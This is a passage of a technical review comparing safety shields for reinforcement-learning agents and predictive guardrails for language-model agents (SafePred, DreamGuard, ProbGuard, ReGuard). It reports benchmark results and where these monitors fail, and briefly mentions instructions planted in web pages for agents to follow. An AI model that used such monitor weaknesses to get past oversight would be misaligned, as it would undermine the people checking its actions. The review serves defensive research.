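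In another experiment, they rewarded an agent for cutting off its opponent, which is risky, and tested it over 1,000 games with and without a shield:

| Training | Wins without a shield in the test | Wins with a shield in the test |
|---|---|---|
| without a shield | 870 | 913 |
| with a shield | 698 | 906 |

The agent that had trained with a shield played much worse and collided more often once the shield was removed. It had never experienced the consequences of the actions the shield blocked. For such an agent, a forecast that assumes no gate can differ greatly from one that assumes the gate stays in place. The forecast without the gate will include many dangerous moves that the gate is meant to refuse.

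### Weighing actions by how safe they are

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield that uses the sensor's probabilities directly, whereas a shield that accepts only "obstacle" or "no obstacle" has to round them. The designer writes safety rules such as "accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with a probability of 0.9", and a program combines them with the sensor readings. If there is an obstacle ahead with a probability of 0.8, accelerating is safe with a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

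Their shield then changes how often the agent takes each action. If the agent would take action *a* in state *s* with a probability of π(*a* | *s*), the new probability is

π⁺(*a* | *s*) = π(*a* | *s*) × P(safe | *s*, *a*) / P(safe | *s*),

where P(safe | *s*) is the average safety of the agent's choices. Suppose the agent would accelerate half the time, and all its other actions are certainly safe. The average safety is then 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating from 50% to about 22%, and the probability of a crash falls from 36% to about 16%. Because the shield still lets the agent accelerate sometimes, it isn't a gate with a fixed limit. A designer who needs one can compare P(safe | *s*, *a*) with a threshold instead.

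In its basic form, the shield considers only immediate danger. Yang and colleagues also extended it to several steps, using a version of Pac-Man as their example. To look *N* steps ahead there, the shield needs sensors that detect a ghost up to *N* squares away, so the number of sensors grows with the horizon. They measured the agent's return, which is its score, and the safety violations it committed during training. Both are on a normalised scale:

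| | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 4 | 12 | 24 | 40 |
| Return (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 | no result |
| Violations (lower is better) | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.57 | no result |
| One-time preparation | 0.29 s | 0.70 s | 1.70 s | 15.94 s |
| Evaluation | 0.01 s | 0.08 s | 0.66 s | 27.39 s |

Looking two steps ahead instead of one brought the largest gain, reducing violations by 21% and raising the return by 0.04. A third step reduced violations by another 12% but raised the return by only 0.01. Each of these extensions made the evaluation about eight times slower, and a fourth step made it about 40 times slower again. Preparation happens only once, but a 27-second evaluation would be far too slow for a car. The gains will level off at different horizons in different tasks. In this game, a short horizon catches much of the danger because a ghost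 has to come close before it can do any harm.

### When a safe path exists but nobody takes it

Another way to look ahead is to try out possible futures in a simulator. Goodall and Belardinelli describe one such method, bounded prescience shielding, which other researchers developed for Atari games. It searches for a safe path of a fixed length that starts with the requested action. If there is none, the shield substitutes an action that does start a safe path. In the worst case, the search must check every path, which takes a lot of computation even at a horizon of five.

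The search assumes the best case, since one safe path is enough for approval. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, found a weakness in this assumption when they tested such a shield on a simulated car that had to stay on a road. Even when the car was dangerously close to the edge, the simulations kept finding a safe continuation, so the shield approved the requested action. But the agent didn't necessarily follow the path that justified the approval.

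Politowicz and colleagues' own shield makes no forecast. Once the car is more than halfway from the centre of the road to the right edge, the shield replaces any steering to the right with an equal amount to the left, and it does the reverse on the other side. With this rule, the agent learned to stay on the road within 40 attempts and did better than the agent whose shield ran simulations. This comparison doesn't show that forecasting is useless, because the rule builds in a margin of half the lane and the simulating shield had no such margin. Politowicz and colleagues also partly blame the simulating shield's model for the worse result. They acknowledge that their rule guarantees safety for only one step and can't keep a car on the road if it has turned too late to overcome its momentum.

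### Keeping a complete plan to safety

The problem with a safe path that nobody takes has a direct solution, which is to store the path and have the gate follow it when necessary. The control engineers Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger developed this idea into the predictive safety filter. The designer first supplies a safe set *C*, which can be much smaller than the largest possible one. "The car is standing still, short of the obstacle" is enough. When the agent requests action *a*, the filter searches for a plan that

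- begins with *a*,
- reaches *C* within *N* steps, counting *a* as the first, and
- passes through no failure state on the way.

If the filter finds such a plan, it allows *a* and stores the rest of the plan as the fallback. If it finds none, it carries out the next action of the plan it stored earlier. (Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter can also adjust a request, by looking for the plan whose first action is closest to what the agent wanted.)

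A finite plan is enough to keep the system safe forever. Suppose the filter holds a valid plan from the present state into *C*. If it approves the next request, it replaces this plan with a new valid one. If it refuses, it takes one step of the old plan, and the remaining steps still lead into *C*. If it keeps refusing until the plan runs out, the system will be in *C*, where some action always keeps it inside. The filter therefore always has a safe next action. For this to work, the system must start with a valid plan or inside *C*, the model must be correct, and something must carry out the fallback reliably.

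Too short a horizon makes a plain collision check allow dangerous actions, but the requirement to end in *C* makes a predictive safety filter block harmless ones instead. The car from the section on dead ends loses 2.5 m/s in every step of full braking. At 10 m/s, with an obstacle 14.5 m away, a four-step collision check let the car keep its speed and crash. A predictive safety filter with a horizon of four blocks that action, because a car that keeps its speed for one step and brakes for three is still moving at 2.5 m/s. Even on an empty road, this filter would never let the car go faster than 7.5 m/s, since the car can't stop from a higher speed in the remaining three steps. A horizon of nine raises the limit to 20 m/s.

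The filter can also approve useful work that the act-then-stop check forbids, such as filling the water tank. Let *C* be the states in which the valve is closed and the level is below 100 litres. At 93 litres, the filter finds the plan "open the valve, wait three seconds, close it", which leaves the level at 99 litres or less. It allows the request and closes the valve itself if the agent doesn't. At 94 litres no such plan exists, so the filter stops at the same level as Alshiekh and colleagues' shield. The act-then-stop check is the special case with a horizon of one, in which *C* contains the states where doing nothing is safe.

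For software, the stored plan might be a script that restores a website's previous version. Before the filter allows the agent to switch to the new version, it has to confirm that the script will still work afterwards. The script won't work if the agent's request also deletes the old files.

When outcomes are uncertain, a fixed list of actions may not fit the state that results. The plan then needs instructions that depend on what happens, such as "brake harder if the road is wet", and it has to reach *C* for every outcome the model allows. Such a plan is harder to find. If the search runs out of time, the filter can follow the stored plan, which keeps the system safe but may block a harmless action.

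Model predictive shielding simulates a single recovery manoeuvre instead of running the search, the approach that Hobbs and colleagues describe for complex systems. In Könighofer and colleagues' description, the designer supplies a fixed safe policy, such as full braking in the present lane. Before each action, the gate checks whether this policy could bring the system from the next state into a safe set within *k* steps. If it couldn't, the safe policy takes over. Each check takes little compute, but a gate that assumes braking refuses a request if the car could then avoid a crash only by swerving. Könighofer and colleagues object that the method replaces an unsafe action with one particular safe action, whereas their own shield lets the agent choose any safe one.

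### Learned world models and safety critics

For many tasks, nobody can supply a model of the surroundings or a simulator, so Goodall and Belardinelli use a world model that a neural network learns from experience. Their method, approximate model-based shielding, builds on latent shielding, an earlier method that simulates the agent's future in a compressed description of the world. This takes little enough computation to look 15 steps ahead. Much longer simulations become unreliable because the model's errors accumulate, so Goodall and Belardinelli also use a safety critic, a second learned component that estimates how dangerous the situation is at the end of the simulation.

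The designer only has to label which states count as violations. When the agent requests an action, the shield does the following:

1. It simulates the action in the world model, lets the agent's own policy choose the next actions, and stops after 15 steps. It repeats this 512 times with different random outcomes.
2. It adds up the predicted cost of violations in each simulation, plus the critic's estimate for everything after the last step.
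3. It counts the simulations whose total cost is below a threshold.
4. It allows the action if at least 99% of them pass. Otherwise, a separate policy, which has learned to avoid violations and ignores the score, chooses the action.

Goodall and Belardinelli wanted a 90% probability of avoiding a violation over the next 30 steps, and they added nine percentage points to allow for errors in the estimate, so at most five of the 512 simulations may fail. With a perfect model, their formula implies that a sample of this size keeps the estimate within the margin at least 99.9% of the time. With a learned model, the guarantee falls to about 75% of the time, and it holds only if the model's error at each step is small enough.

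The critic extends the check from 15 steps to 30 without any more simulation. It estimates the expected cost of future violations,

*V*(*s*) = E[*c*₁ + γ*c*₂ + γ²*c*₃ + …],

where *c*ₜ is the cost at step *t* and γ again makes later steps count for less. If a violation costs 1, the threshold for a simulation is γ²⁹, which is the cost of a violation at step 30. A violation within 30 steps costs at least that much, so a simulation whose total stays below the threshold should contain none.

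This reasoning works when the total cost comes from one definite future, but the critic estimates an average over many. Suppose all 512 simulations end in a state from which half of the possible futures lead to a violation almost immediately. The critic then adds about 0.5 to each simulation's total cost. With γ at 0.99, the threshold is about 0.75, so every simulation passes and the shield allows the action, although the real risk is about 50%. Beyond the simulated steps, the check can therefore be much more lenient than its 90% target suggests. Goodall and Belardinelli train two critics and use the lower estimate, which reduces false blocks but also makes the check more lenient.

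The shield makes a different error by simulating the agent's own policy as if the safer policy would never take over. This is an ungated forecast, so the shield, like the gate in the upgrade example, can block an action that a later intervention would have made safe.

They tested the shield on five Atari games, adding it to DreamerV3, an agent that already learns a world model in order to plan. Each game had its own safety rules. In Seaquest, for example, the agent's submarine must not be hit, run out of oxygen or surface without a rescued diver. The table gives the violations during training and the best score:

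| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Change | Best score without shield | Best score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | −33% | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | −92% | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | −21% | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | −97% | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | −45% | 4,860 | 145,550 |

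The shield reduced violations in every game without a notable loss of score. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that scores often rose because avoiding violations also helps win these games, which won't be true of every task. A version of DreamerV3 that received a penalty for violations did worse than the shielded one in all five games, and in two of them it committed more violations than the ordinary version.

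Each agent trained only once on each game, so chance may explain some of the differences. In Enduro, two agents with neither a world model nor a shield committed fewer violations than the shielded one. Even the best result includes more than 10,000 violations in 10 million steps. Many may have occurred early in training, when the world model, the critics and the safer policy had learned very little. A designer with a reliable fallback, such as braking, can use it in place of the learned policy, but deciding when to brake still depends on the learned forecast.

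## Gates for language-model agents: current-action checks and predictive guardrails compared

The shields for games and vehicles start with a fixed set of actions, a model or simulator of what each action does, and a test for failure that a program can run. A language-model agent doing office work has none of these. It can type any command or sentence, so the gate can't work out the risk of each alternative in advance. Nobody has written down how a company's mail system, shared drive and staff will respond to every request. The designer usually describes harm in words, such as "don't expose confidential data", which the gate has to interpret case by case.

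Some designers have the gate judge each action in its current context, without explicit forecasts. Others learn forecasts from recorded runs, rely on a language model's general knowledge, or train the gate on outcomes in a simulator. The developers tested their own guardrails and chose the benchmarks, competitors and settings.

### Judging the current action

OSGuard, a set of tests by Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, measures how well a guardrail can judge a single action without a record of earlier steps. The guardrail labels each action as allowed, unrelated (harmless but no help with the task) or unsafe. People labelled 324 actions using the same information the guardrail gets, and found 80 allowed, 116 unrelated and 128 unsafe.

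The best guardrail labelled 79.9% of the actions correctly. Its error rate doesn't measure how often it would wrongly block an agent's work, because the test counts confusing an unrelated action with an unsafe one as an error, although a gate could stop both. The mix of actions also differs from ordinary use. For 217 of the 324 actions, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan interrupted an agent at work and had a language model invent a different task and propose a step towards it. None of these actions was allowed, and a guardrail can catch many of them by comparing the action with the instruction. Accuracy was substantially lower on actions from tasks where the danger came from the state of the computer.

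The tasks are 45 variants of 40 exercises from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. Each variant keeps the original instruction but adds files, permissions or settings that make a convenient shortcut harmful, while leaving a safe route. Without a guardrail, an agent completed 28 variants safely (62.2%) and 17 unsafely (37.8%). With the best guardrail, it still completed 28 safely, but unsafe completions fell only to 15. Any false blocks therefore didn't reduce the number of safe completions, but the guardrail didn't prevent most of the harmful shortcuts.

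A forecast wouldn't necessarily have caught them. If the agent is about to edit a decoy file, the gate has to identify the right file, and a gate that misidentifies it will also predict the wrong consequences. Giving the gate more history might help in some cases. StepGuard, for example, considers earlier steps but still judges only one candidate action at a time.

### Counting what happened in earlier runs

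Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard* (first released as Pro2Guard), replace the missing transition rules with statistics from recorded runs. Their monitor works as follows:

1. The designer picks a few yes-or-no features that matter for safety, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is an abstract state, and the designer marks some of these states as unsafe.
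2. A program goes through recorded runs and counts how often each abstract state follows each other one. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one.
3. While the agent works, the monitor identifies the present abstract state and computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe one.
4. If that probability is below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or sends it a warning.

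Suppose the counts describe a household robot that must not leave a lit stove unattended for more than ten minutes. In the kitchen with the stove on, it finishes and turns the stove off with a probability of 0.8 or leaves the room with a probability of 0.2. Once outside, it returns in time with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise stays away too long. If *p* is the probability of staying safe from inside the kitchen and *q* the probability from outside, then

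*p* = 0.8 + 0.2*q* and *q* = 0.7*p*,

which gives about 0.93 for *p* and 0.65 for *q*. With θ at 0.7, the monitor lets the robot cook but intervenes when it leaves the kitchen.

A rare transition may never appear in the records, and plain counting would then give it a probability of zero. Wang and colleagues therefore add one to the count of every physically possible transition. If a state occurs 28 times, has three possible next states, and never leads directly to the unsafe one, the estimated probability of that transition becomes 1/31, or about 3%.

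The monitor can also handle deadlines. For the rule that a car must stop within ten seconds of meeting a yellow light at a stop line, Wang and colleagues add a countdown to the state. When the countdown runs out, the system enters an ordinary failure state, and the monitor can compute the probability of reaching that state in advance. The monitor can therefore predict unfulfilled obligations, which a gate that only checks for forbidden actions would miss.

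ProbGuard forecasts later behaviour with no fixed horizon. The forecast doesn't include the effect of the monitor's later interventions, because the counts it is based on come from runs recorded before deployment. The published algorithm also computes its score from the present state alone, so two different requests in the same state get the same score. To judge the requested action, a gate would have to apply the calculation to the state that the action leads to.

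Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. They measured how long before a collision or traffic violation the monitor raised an alarm in seven scenarios, and how often it raised one in safe runs:

| Threshold θ | Safe runs with a false alarm | Shortest warning | Longest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
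| 0.3 | 0% | 0.01 s | 15.84 s |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.01 s | 23.02 s |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0.77 s | 38.66 s |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that also raised an alarm in every safe run, so an alarm at that setting carries no information. The 15.84-second warning came from a threshold with no false alarms, but at that threshold the warning came less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios. REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close a car is to breaking a rule, did better than its default results suggest. At its most sensitive setting, it warned earlier than ProbGuard at θ = 0.3 in three scenarios, later in two and at the same time in two. The two monitors are hard to rank without false-alarm rates for REDriver.

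The household tests did involve a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which controlled a simulated robot:

| Monitor's response | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

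Stopping runs at θ = 0.9 reduced unsafe runs by 94% and completed tasks by 82%. Stopping runs at random would reduce both by equal proportions, so much of the apparent safety came from stopping nearly everything. Warnings worked better, reducing unsafe runs by 65% and completed tasks by 20%. But each warning also quotes the safety rule at stake, and a reminder of the rule might have helped without any forecast.

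According to *DreamGuard*, SafetyDrift likewise estimates the probability of a future violation from safety states its designers defined by hand. In both systems, people have to decide in advance which features matter, which is feasible for a stove but harder for an office agent with hundreds of tools.

### Asking a language model what will follow

A language model has some general knowledge of what happens when somebody deletes a log or changes a setting. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a world model for agents that operate computers. In one example, an agent that has to get a Python project running changes the operating system's own version of Python. The project then runs, but system programs that depend on the old version may break, and repairs may require reinstalling the system.

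Before the agent starts, a language model turns written safety policies into a structured list and removes duplicates. The system adds a general rule that actions must serve the user's task. For each candidate action, it then goes through these steps:

1. A language model receives the task, the present interface, the action, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven earlier steps.
2. It predicts the immediate change in the interface, such as a dialogue box opening.
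3. It also describes the long-term effect on the task, including obstacles and changes that the agent can't reverse.
4. It compares both predictions with the rules and lists any violations, from which the system calculates a risk score.
5. If the risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

SafePred prompts a model to describe in words which steps typically follow an action like the requested one and what that action might make impossible. Chen and colleagues chose this loose forecast over simulating a sequence of later interface states because errors build up over several predicted steps. The prompt omits the fact that the guardrail will check those later steps too, so the forecast doesn't account for those checks.

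The SafePred paper tests its guardrail with an agent based on GPT-4o on two benchmarks, WASP and OS-Harm. In WASP, which is for web agents, attackers plant instructions in pages that the agent reads. OS-Harm covers similar attacks on desktop agents, as well as mistakes that agents make on their own. The paper's main comparison is with HarmonyGuard, which checks each action against written policies and also gives corrective feedback. Both guardrails ran on Qwen3-Max.

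| Guardrail | Obeyed the rules, WASP | Completed the task, WASP | Obeyed the rules, OS-Harm | Completed the task, OS-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 54.8% | 63.1% | 87.0% | 22.0% |
| rules in the agent's prompt | 89.3% | 61.9% | 92.0% | 17.0% |
| HarmonyGuard | 92.9% | 76.2% | 93.0% | 24.0% |
| SafePred | 97.6% | 97.6% | 99.0% | 35.0% |

The reported 21.4% utility gain is the percentage-point difference between SafePred and HarmonyGuard in the share of WASP tasks completed. A language model judged whether the agent had obeyed the rules.

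These results are limited evidence about long-term foresight, because Chen and colleagues class every WASP attack as a short-term risk. They class 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, including tasks where the agent might store a password in plain text or weaken file permissions. On those tasks, the agent obeyed the rules in 41 cases without a guardrail, 41 with HarmonyGuard and all 44 with SafePred. With a general safety reminder, it also obeyed them in all 44 but completed only one task.

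SafePred's printed completion rate for the long-term tasks is 35.0%, the same as for the whole benchmark, but the totals for the whole benchmark and the short-term tasks imply 11 of 44, or 25.0%. Without any guardrail, the agent completed ten of the long-term tasks. When Chen and colleagues removed only the long-term prediction from SafePred, the agent again completed ten, and it obeyed the rules in 41 runs. Long-term prediction therefore accounts for three more compliant runs and one more completed task, which is little evidence either way.

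SafeMCP also has a language model reason ahead about how the agent's environment will respond. The model can cover tools that nobody anticipated, whereas ProbGuard would need new features and recordings for them. But the quality of its forecasts depends on how accurately it represents the particular system.

### Recognising the run-up to a hazard

*DreamGuard* uses a small neural network instead of having a language model reread the record at every step. A separate language model converts the instruction, the latest observation and the requested action into lists of numbers. The network combines these with a compact summary of what has happened so far and predicts what the summary will be after the action. It then derives two scores from this prediction, one for immediate danger and one for accumulated risk.

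The developers trained the accumulated-risk score on runs in which the first hazardous step was known. The training value is 1 for the hazardous step and the step before it, about 0.51 two steps before, about 0.26 three steps before, and 0 for earlier steps. For instance, when an agent moves an internal file into a shared folder, the score should rise if similar moves in the training runs soon led to a leak.

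The guardrail keeps two averages of the accumulated-risk score, one that fades slowly and one over the last few steps. It then combines them with the immediate-danger score. If all three had full weight, the formula would be

*S* = 1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*)(1 − *r*),

where *h* is the immediate danger and *m* and *r* are the two averages. With *h* at 0.2 and both averages at 0.4, *S* is about 0.71, so several weak signals can produce a strong one. (The actual formula gives each term its own weight.) The guardrail blocks an action when the immediate danger exceeds one limit, and holds it when *S* exceeds another.

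DreamGuard explicitly predicts only the next summary and no later actions. Its accumulated-risk score still implicitly forecasts up to three further steps, because the score's training values depend on what the agents in the recorded runs went on to do. This forecast is ungated, meaning that it doesn't account for a later check that could have stopped the leak.

The developers trained DreamGuard on part of the SafetyDrift benchmark and tested it on the rest. It intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of the unsafe runs, on average 3.63 steps early, and raised a false alarm in 3.7% of the safe ones. The next-best guardrails, GuardAgent and TRACES, both intervened early in 87.1% of unsafe runs, but raised false alarms in 66.7% and 33.3% of safe runs, respectively. The test was small, and the comparison may not be exact because the guardrails may have been scored on different numbers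 of unsafe runs. DreamGuard's 96.3% fits 26 of 27 runs, but 87.1% isn't possible with 27 runs and fits 27 of 31.

The average of 3.63 steps is surprising because the training values are zero more than three steps before a hazard. Some alarms must have come earlier than DreamGuard was trained to raise them. It may partly have learned which kinds of task tend to end badly, and raised the alarm before the agent had done anything that pointed to a particular hazard. On three other benchmarks, with the same alarm limits, false alarms rose to between 9.8% and 29.4% of safe runs.

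In a further test, the guardrail checked a working agent based on GPT-5.1 in 100 cases with simulated tools, 48 of them unsafe and 52 harmless. Without a guardrail, 9 of the unsafe cases (18.75%) ended safely, and the agent completed 94.23% of the harmless tasks. With DreamGuard, the predictive guardrail, 35 unsafe cases (72.92%) ended safely, and the agent completed 90.38% of the harmless tasks. With TS-Guard, which the developers class as reactive, 32 unsafe cases (66.67%) ended safely, and the agent completed the same share of harmless tasks as with DreamGuard.

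### Learning which situations are still recoverable

A guardrail can also learn from what eventually happens after each action. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) use safety-filter theory from control engineering to build such a guardrail for language-model agents, called ReGuard, in *From Refusal to Recovery*. The designer supplies a margin ℓ(*s*), which is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. The margin could be the distance to the nearest obstacle for a car, or the budget minus the total price of the items in the cart for a shopping agent.

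The value *V*(*z*) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent acts as safely as possible from now on, where *z* is the guardrail's internal representation of the text it has received. The score of a requested action is

*Q*(*z*, *a*) = min{ℓ(*s′*), E[*V*(*z′*)]},

where E stands for the average over possible outcomes. If the score is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the guardrail replaces it with the action that has the highest score. ReGuard learns these scores by trial and error in a simulator. In an exact and predictable world, the states with a value of at least zero would form the largest safe set, *S*∞. With uncertain outcomes, the average can hide a serious risk. If an action leads to a value of +10 half the time and −5 the other half, the average is +2.5 and the guardrail allows it as long as the next state is safe.

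In one of the shopping tests, an agent can reach a dead end. It has a budget of $50 and a cart of seven items worth $469.89, and it can remove at most five before checkout. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters first removed items priced at $68.50 and $23.95. It could still have finished with the items priced at $14.47 and $16.99. Instead, it removed the $14.47 item, which lowered the cart's total but made the budget impossible to meet, because the cheapest two items left cost $50.99 together. If only the margin at checkout counts, the best attainable value fell from +$18.54 to −$0.99, so a gate with a correct value function would have blocked that removal. ReGuard finished with a cart of $40.94.

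ReGuard assumes the best case, but it has a recovery policy that can carry out the safe continuation if the agent doesn't. It therefore avoids the simulating shield's problem of repeatedly finding safe paths that the agent didn't take. This works only if the recovery policy is good enough. In the driving tests, ReGuard correctly identified only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery then failed. It wrongly rejected 1% of the actions from which the best recovery would have succeeded.

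Pandya and colleagues tested three simulated tasks. In the first, a car had to pass obstacles using only text descriptions of its surroundings. When each system's own policy drove throughout, the results were:

| System | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| safety filter with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, with text only | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, untrained for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |

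ReGuard is a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters, trained on outcomes. In the shopping task, it met the budget from seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o did equally well without this training, and the three Llama models that lacked it succeeded from four or five. Training on outcomes therefore made up for a large gap in general ability, though eight carts are too few to tell the better systems apart.

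In the third task, the guardrail advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. Advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% when the driver listened only to urgent warnings. But the filter that used exact positions gave the guardrail the correct steering direction, so the test shows that the guardrail could phrase advice persuasively, not that it could find the safe action from the text. The guardrail also intervened in 62.1% of steps, and in 72.4% when the driver listened only to urgent warnings, far more often than most people would accept.

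### How much of the gain comes from foresight

A predictive guardrail can beat a reactive one because it predicts, but also because it has more history, better rules, a stronger model or more helpful advice for the agent. To isolate foresight, the two would have to differ in nothing else. The published comparisons differ in how close they come:

| Guardrail | Relevant comparison | Same history and rules? |
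|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard | household agent without a monitor | no, the agent had no monitor to remind it of the rules |
| SafePred | HarmonyGuard on the same language model | uncertain, because HarmonyGuard ran in its default configuration |
| DreamGuard | other guardrails, and versions of itself with parts removed | same input fields where the design allowed |
| ReGuard | one-step monitor based on the same language model | same text, but training labels that covered only the next state |

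Wang and colleagues compare ProbGuard's token use with that of AgentSpec, a guardrail with hand-written rules, but they don't compare the two on unsafe runs. The household results are therefore stronger evidence for using a monitor than for using a predictive one.

SafePred had advantages besides its forecast. Its rule against straying from the task can expose a planted instruction without any prediction, and its feedback includes a revised plan. Chen and colleagues also had several guardrails label recorded WASP steps as safe or unsafe, without giving the agent advice. SafePred was right in 90.6% of cases, compared with 89.5% for HarmonyGuard and 89.4% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a reactive model. SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe steps, HarmonyGuard 5.2%, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b 2.5%. SafePred's small lead in accuracy can't easily explain its 21.4-point lead in completed tasks, so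 the advice and replanning probably account for most of that difference.

SafePred also did much worse when DreamGuard's developers tested it. In their 100 cases with a working agent, SafePred made 41.67% of the unsafe cases safe, and the agent still completed 67.31% of the harmless tasks. Several reactive guardrails did better. The ranking clearly depends on who runs the test, although the benchmark was also different and developers may not set up a competitor's system as well as it could be.

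DreamGuard's developers removed parts of their own system and tested each version on ASSE-Security, a benchmark of mostly immediate hazards:

| Version | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs with a false alarm | Unsafe runs caught before the hazardous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 77.2% | 9.8% | 34.8% |
| no prediction of the next summary | 76.1% | 25.4% | 43.2% |
| no accumulated-risk score | 83.4% | 24.9% | 25.8% |
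| neither memory nor prediction | 100.0% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

The version without memory or prediction caught every unsafe run but also raised alarms in most safe runs. Adding memory of earlier steps reduced the false-alarm rate to 25.4%. Predicting the next summary as well reduced it to 9.8% and hardly changed how many unsafe runs the guardrail caught. Memory therefore appears to matter more here than prediction. Adding the accumulated-risk score produced more early interventions, but the complete system missed more unsafe runs than the version without the score.

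Pandya and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of foresight. They trained a second monitor on the same small Llama model, but labelled each action only by whether the next state was a failure. They paired it with a recovery policy that reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the car from the start. With the one-step monitor, the same policy did not substantially improve on the unguarded agents, because the monitor handed over control too late. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents. The training methods also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole gap, but a late handover is the failure we would expect from the stopping-distance example.

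The recovery policy in that test had learned to choose single actions without experiencing their long-term outcomes. Its training labels came from the filter with exact positions, which took those outcomes into account. When a language model supplied the labels instead, the resulting policy reached the goal in only 44.4% of runs. Like the water-tank shield, a system that judges one action at a time can still avoid distant failures if an earlier analysis has looked ahead. Such labels are hard to obtain for an office agent because they require a reliable simulator or a record of what eventually happened.

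## Modelling error: how far ahead a prediction can be trusted

The further ahead a gate looks, the more it has to model. Every check needs the first entry in this table, and each of the others adds something to it:

| Check | What the gate has to get right |
|---|---|
| next state only | the action's immediate effect, and which states count as failures |
| act-then-stop | also what other people and programs will do if the agent stops |
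| sequence ending in a fallback | also what the fallback will do, and how the surroundings will respond to it |
| sequence with a forecast of the agent | also the agent's later choices, and how the surroundings will respond to each one |

Other people's choices can be hard to predict even one step ahead. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested language models on records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and then carry them out together. Given everybody's orders, a small model trained on these records predicted the whole next board correctly in 65.1% of cases. Given only one player's orders, it was right in 20.8% of cases overall and in 1.8% of the phases in which armies move and fight. Larger models and more of the game's history helped little. A safety gate has to predict only whether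 the result is a failure, which requires less than a perfect board, but it rarely has other people's plans in advance.

Forecasting what happens if the agent does nothing may be harder than forecasting what its action does. When Ni and colleagues also tested forecasts on trades from Polymarket, a betting market, knowing the other traders' orders hardly improved the forecast when the agent's own large order moved the price, but improved it substantially when the agent was idle. An act-then-stop check depends on forecasting what happens while the agent is idle. Models can also predict a difference between two futures that are the same. When the researchers replaced a player's orders in Diplomacy with others that led to the same board, two trained models still predicted a difference in 51.5% and 59.6% of cases. A gate that compares acting with doing nothing could therefore block an action because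 its model predicts an effect that the action would not have.

### How errors grow with the horizon

To look several steps ahead, a gate usually feeds each prediction into the next one. The second prediction then starts from a slightly wrong state. Suppose that every one-step prediction is off by at most ε, and that two states a distance *d* apart are at most *L* × *d* apart one step later if the same action follows. If *e*ₙ is the error after *n* steps, then

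*e*ₙ₊₁ ≤ *L* × *e*ₙ + ε.

The first term is the old error, enlarged or reduced by the system's own motion, and the second is the new error. Starting from *e*₀ = 0, this gives

*e*ₙ ≤ ε × (1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ⁿ⁻¹).

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version that also covers random outcomes, and show that errors in some simple systems do reach the bound. With a one-step error of 1 cm, the largest possible errors are:

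| *L* | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 cm | 1.9 cm | 2.0 cm | 2.0 cm |
| 1 | 1 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| 1.2 | 1 cm | 7.4 cm | 26 cm | 1.9 m |
| 1.5 | 1 cm | 13 cm | 1.1 m | 66 m |

The useful horizon therefore depends on how much room for error the system has. If a predicted path passes 25 cm from an obstacle, the gate can rely on it for 25 steps when *L* is 1, 9 when *L* is 1.2 and 6 when *L* is 1.5. When *L* is 0.5, the gate can rely on the path indefinitely because the system damps its own errors, as a thermostat-controlled room does but a car on ice doesn't.

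This bound assumes that the gate has the right sequence of actions, as it does when the agent submits a whole sequence at once. If the gate also has to forecast the agent's choices, that forecast adds errors of its own. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, give a bound for this case. It measures error as the largest difference between the predicted and the true probability of any event, which also makes it usable where distances in centimetres mean nothing. If the model of the surroundings is off by at most ε₁ at each step and the model of the agent by at most ε₂, the predicted probabilities after *n* steps are off by at most

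*n* × (ε₁ + ε₂).

Suppose both errors are half a percentage point per step, and the gate blocks any action with more than a 5% risk of failure. After six steps, the forecast can be off by up to six percentage points. If each error puts the world permanently on a different path, the true risk can be nearly 6% (1 − 0.99⁶) even though the gate forecast zero. A forecast of zero risk therefore guarantees a true risk below 5% for only five steps.

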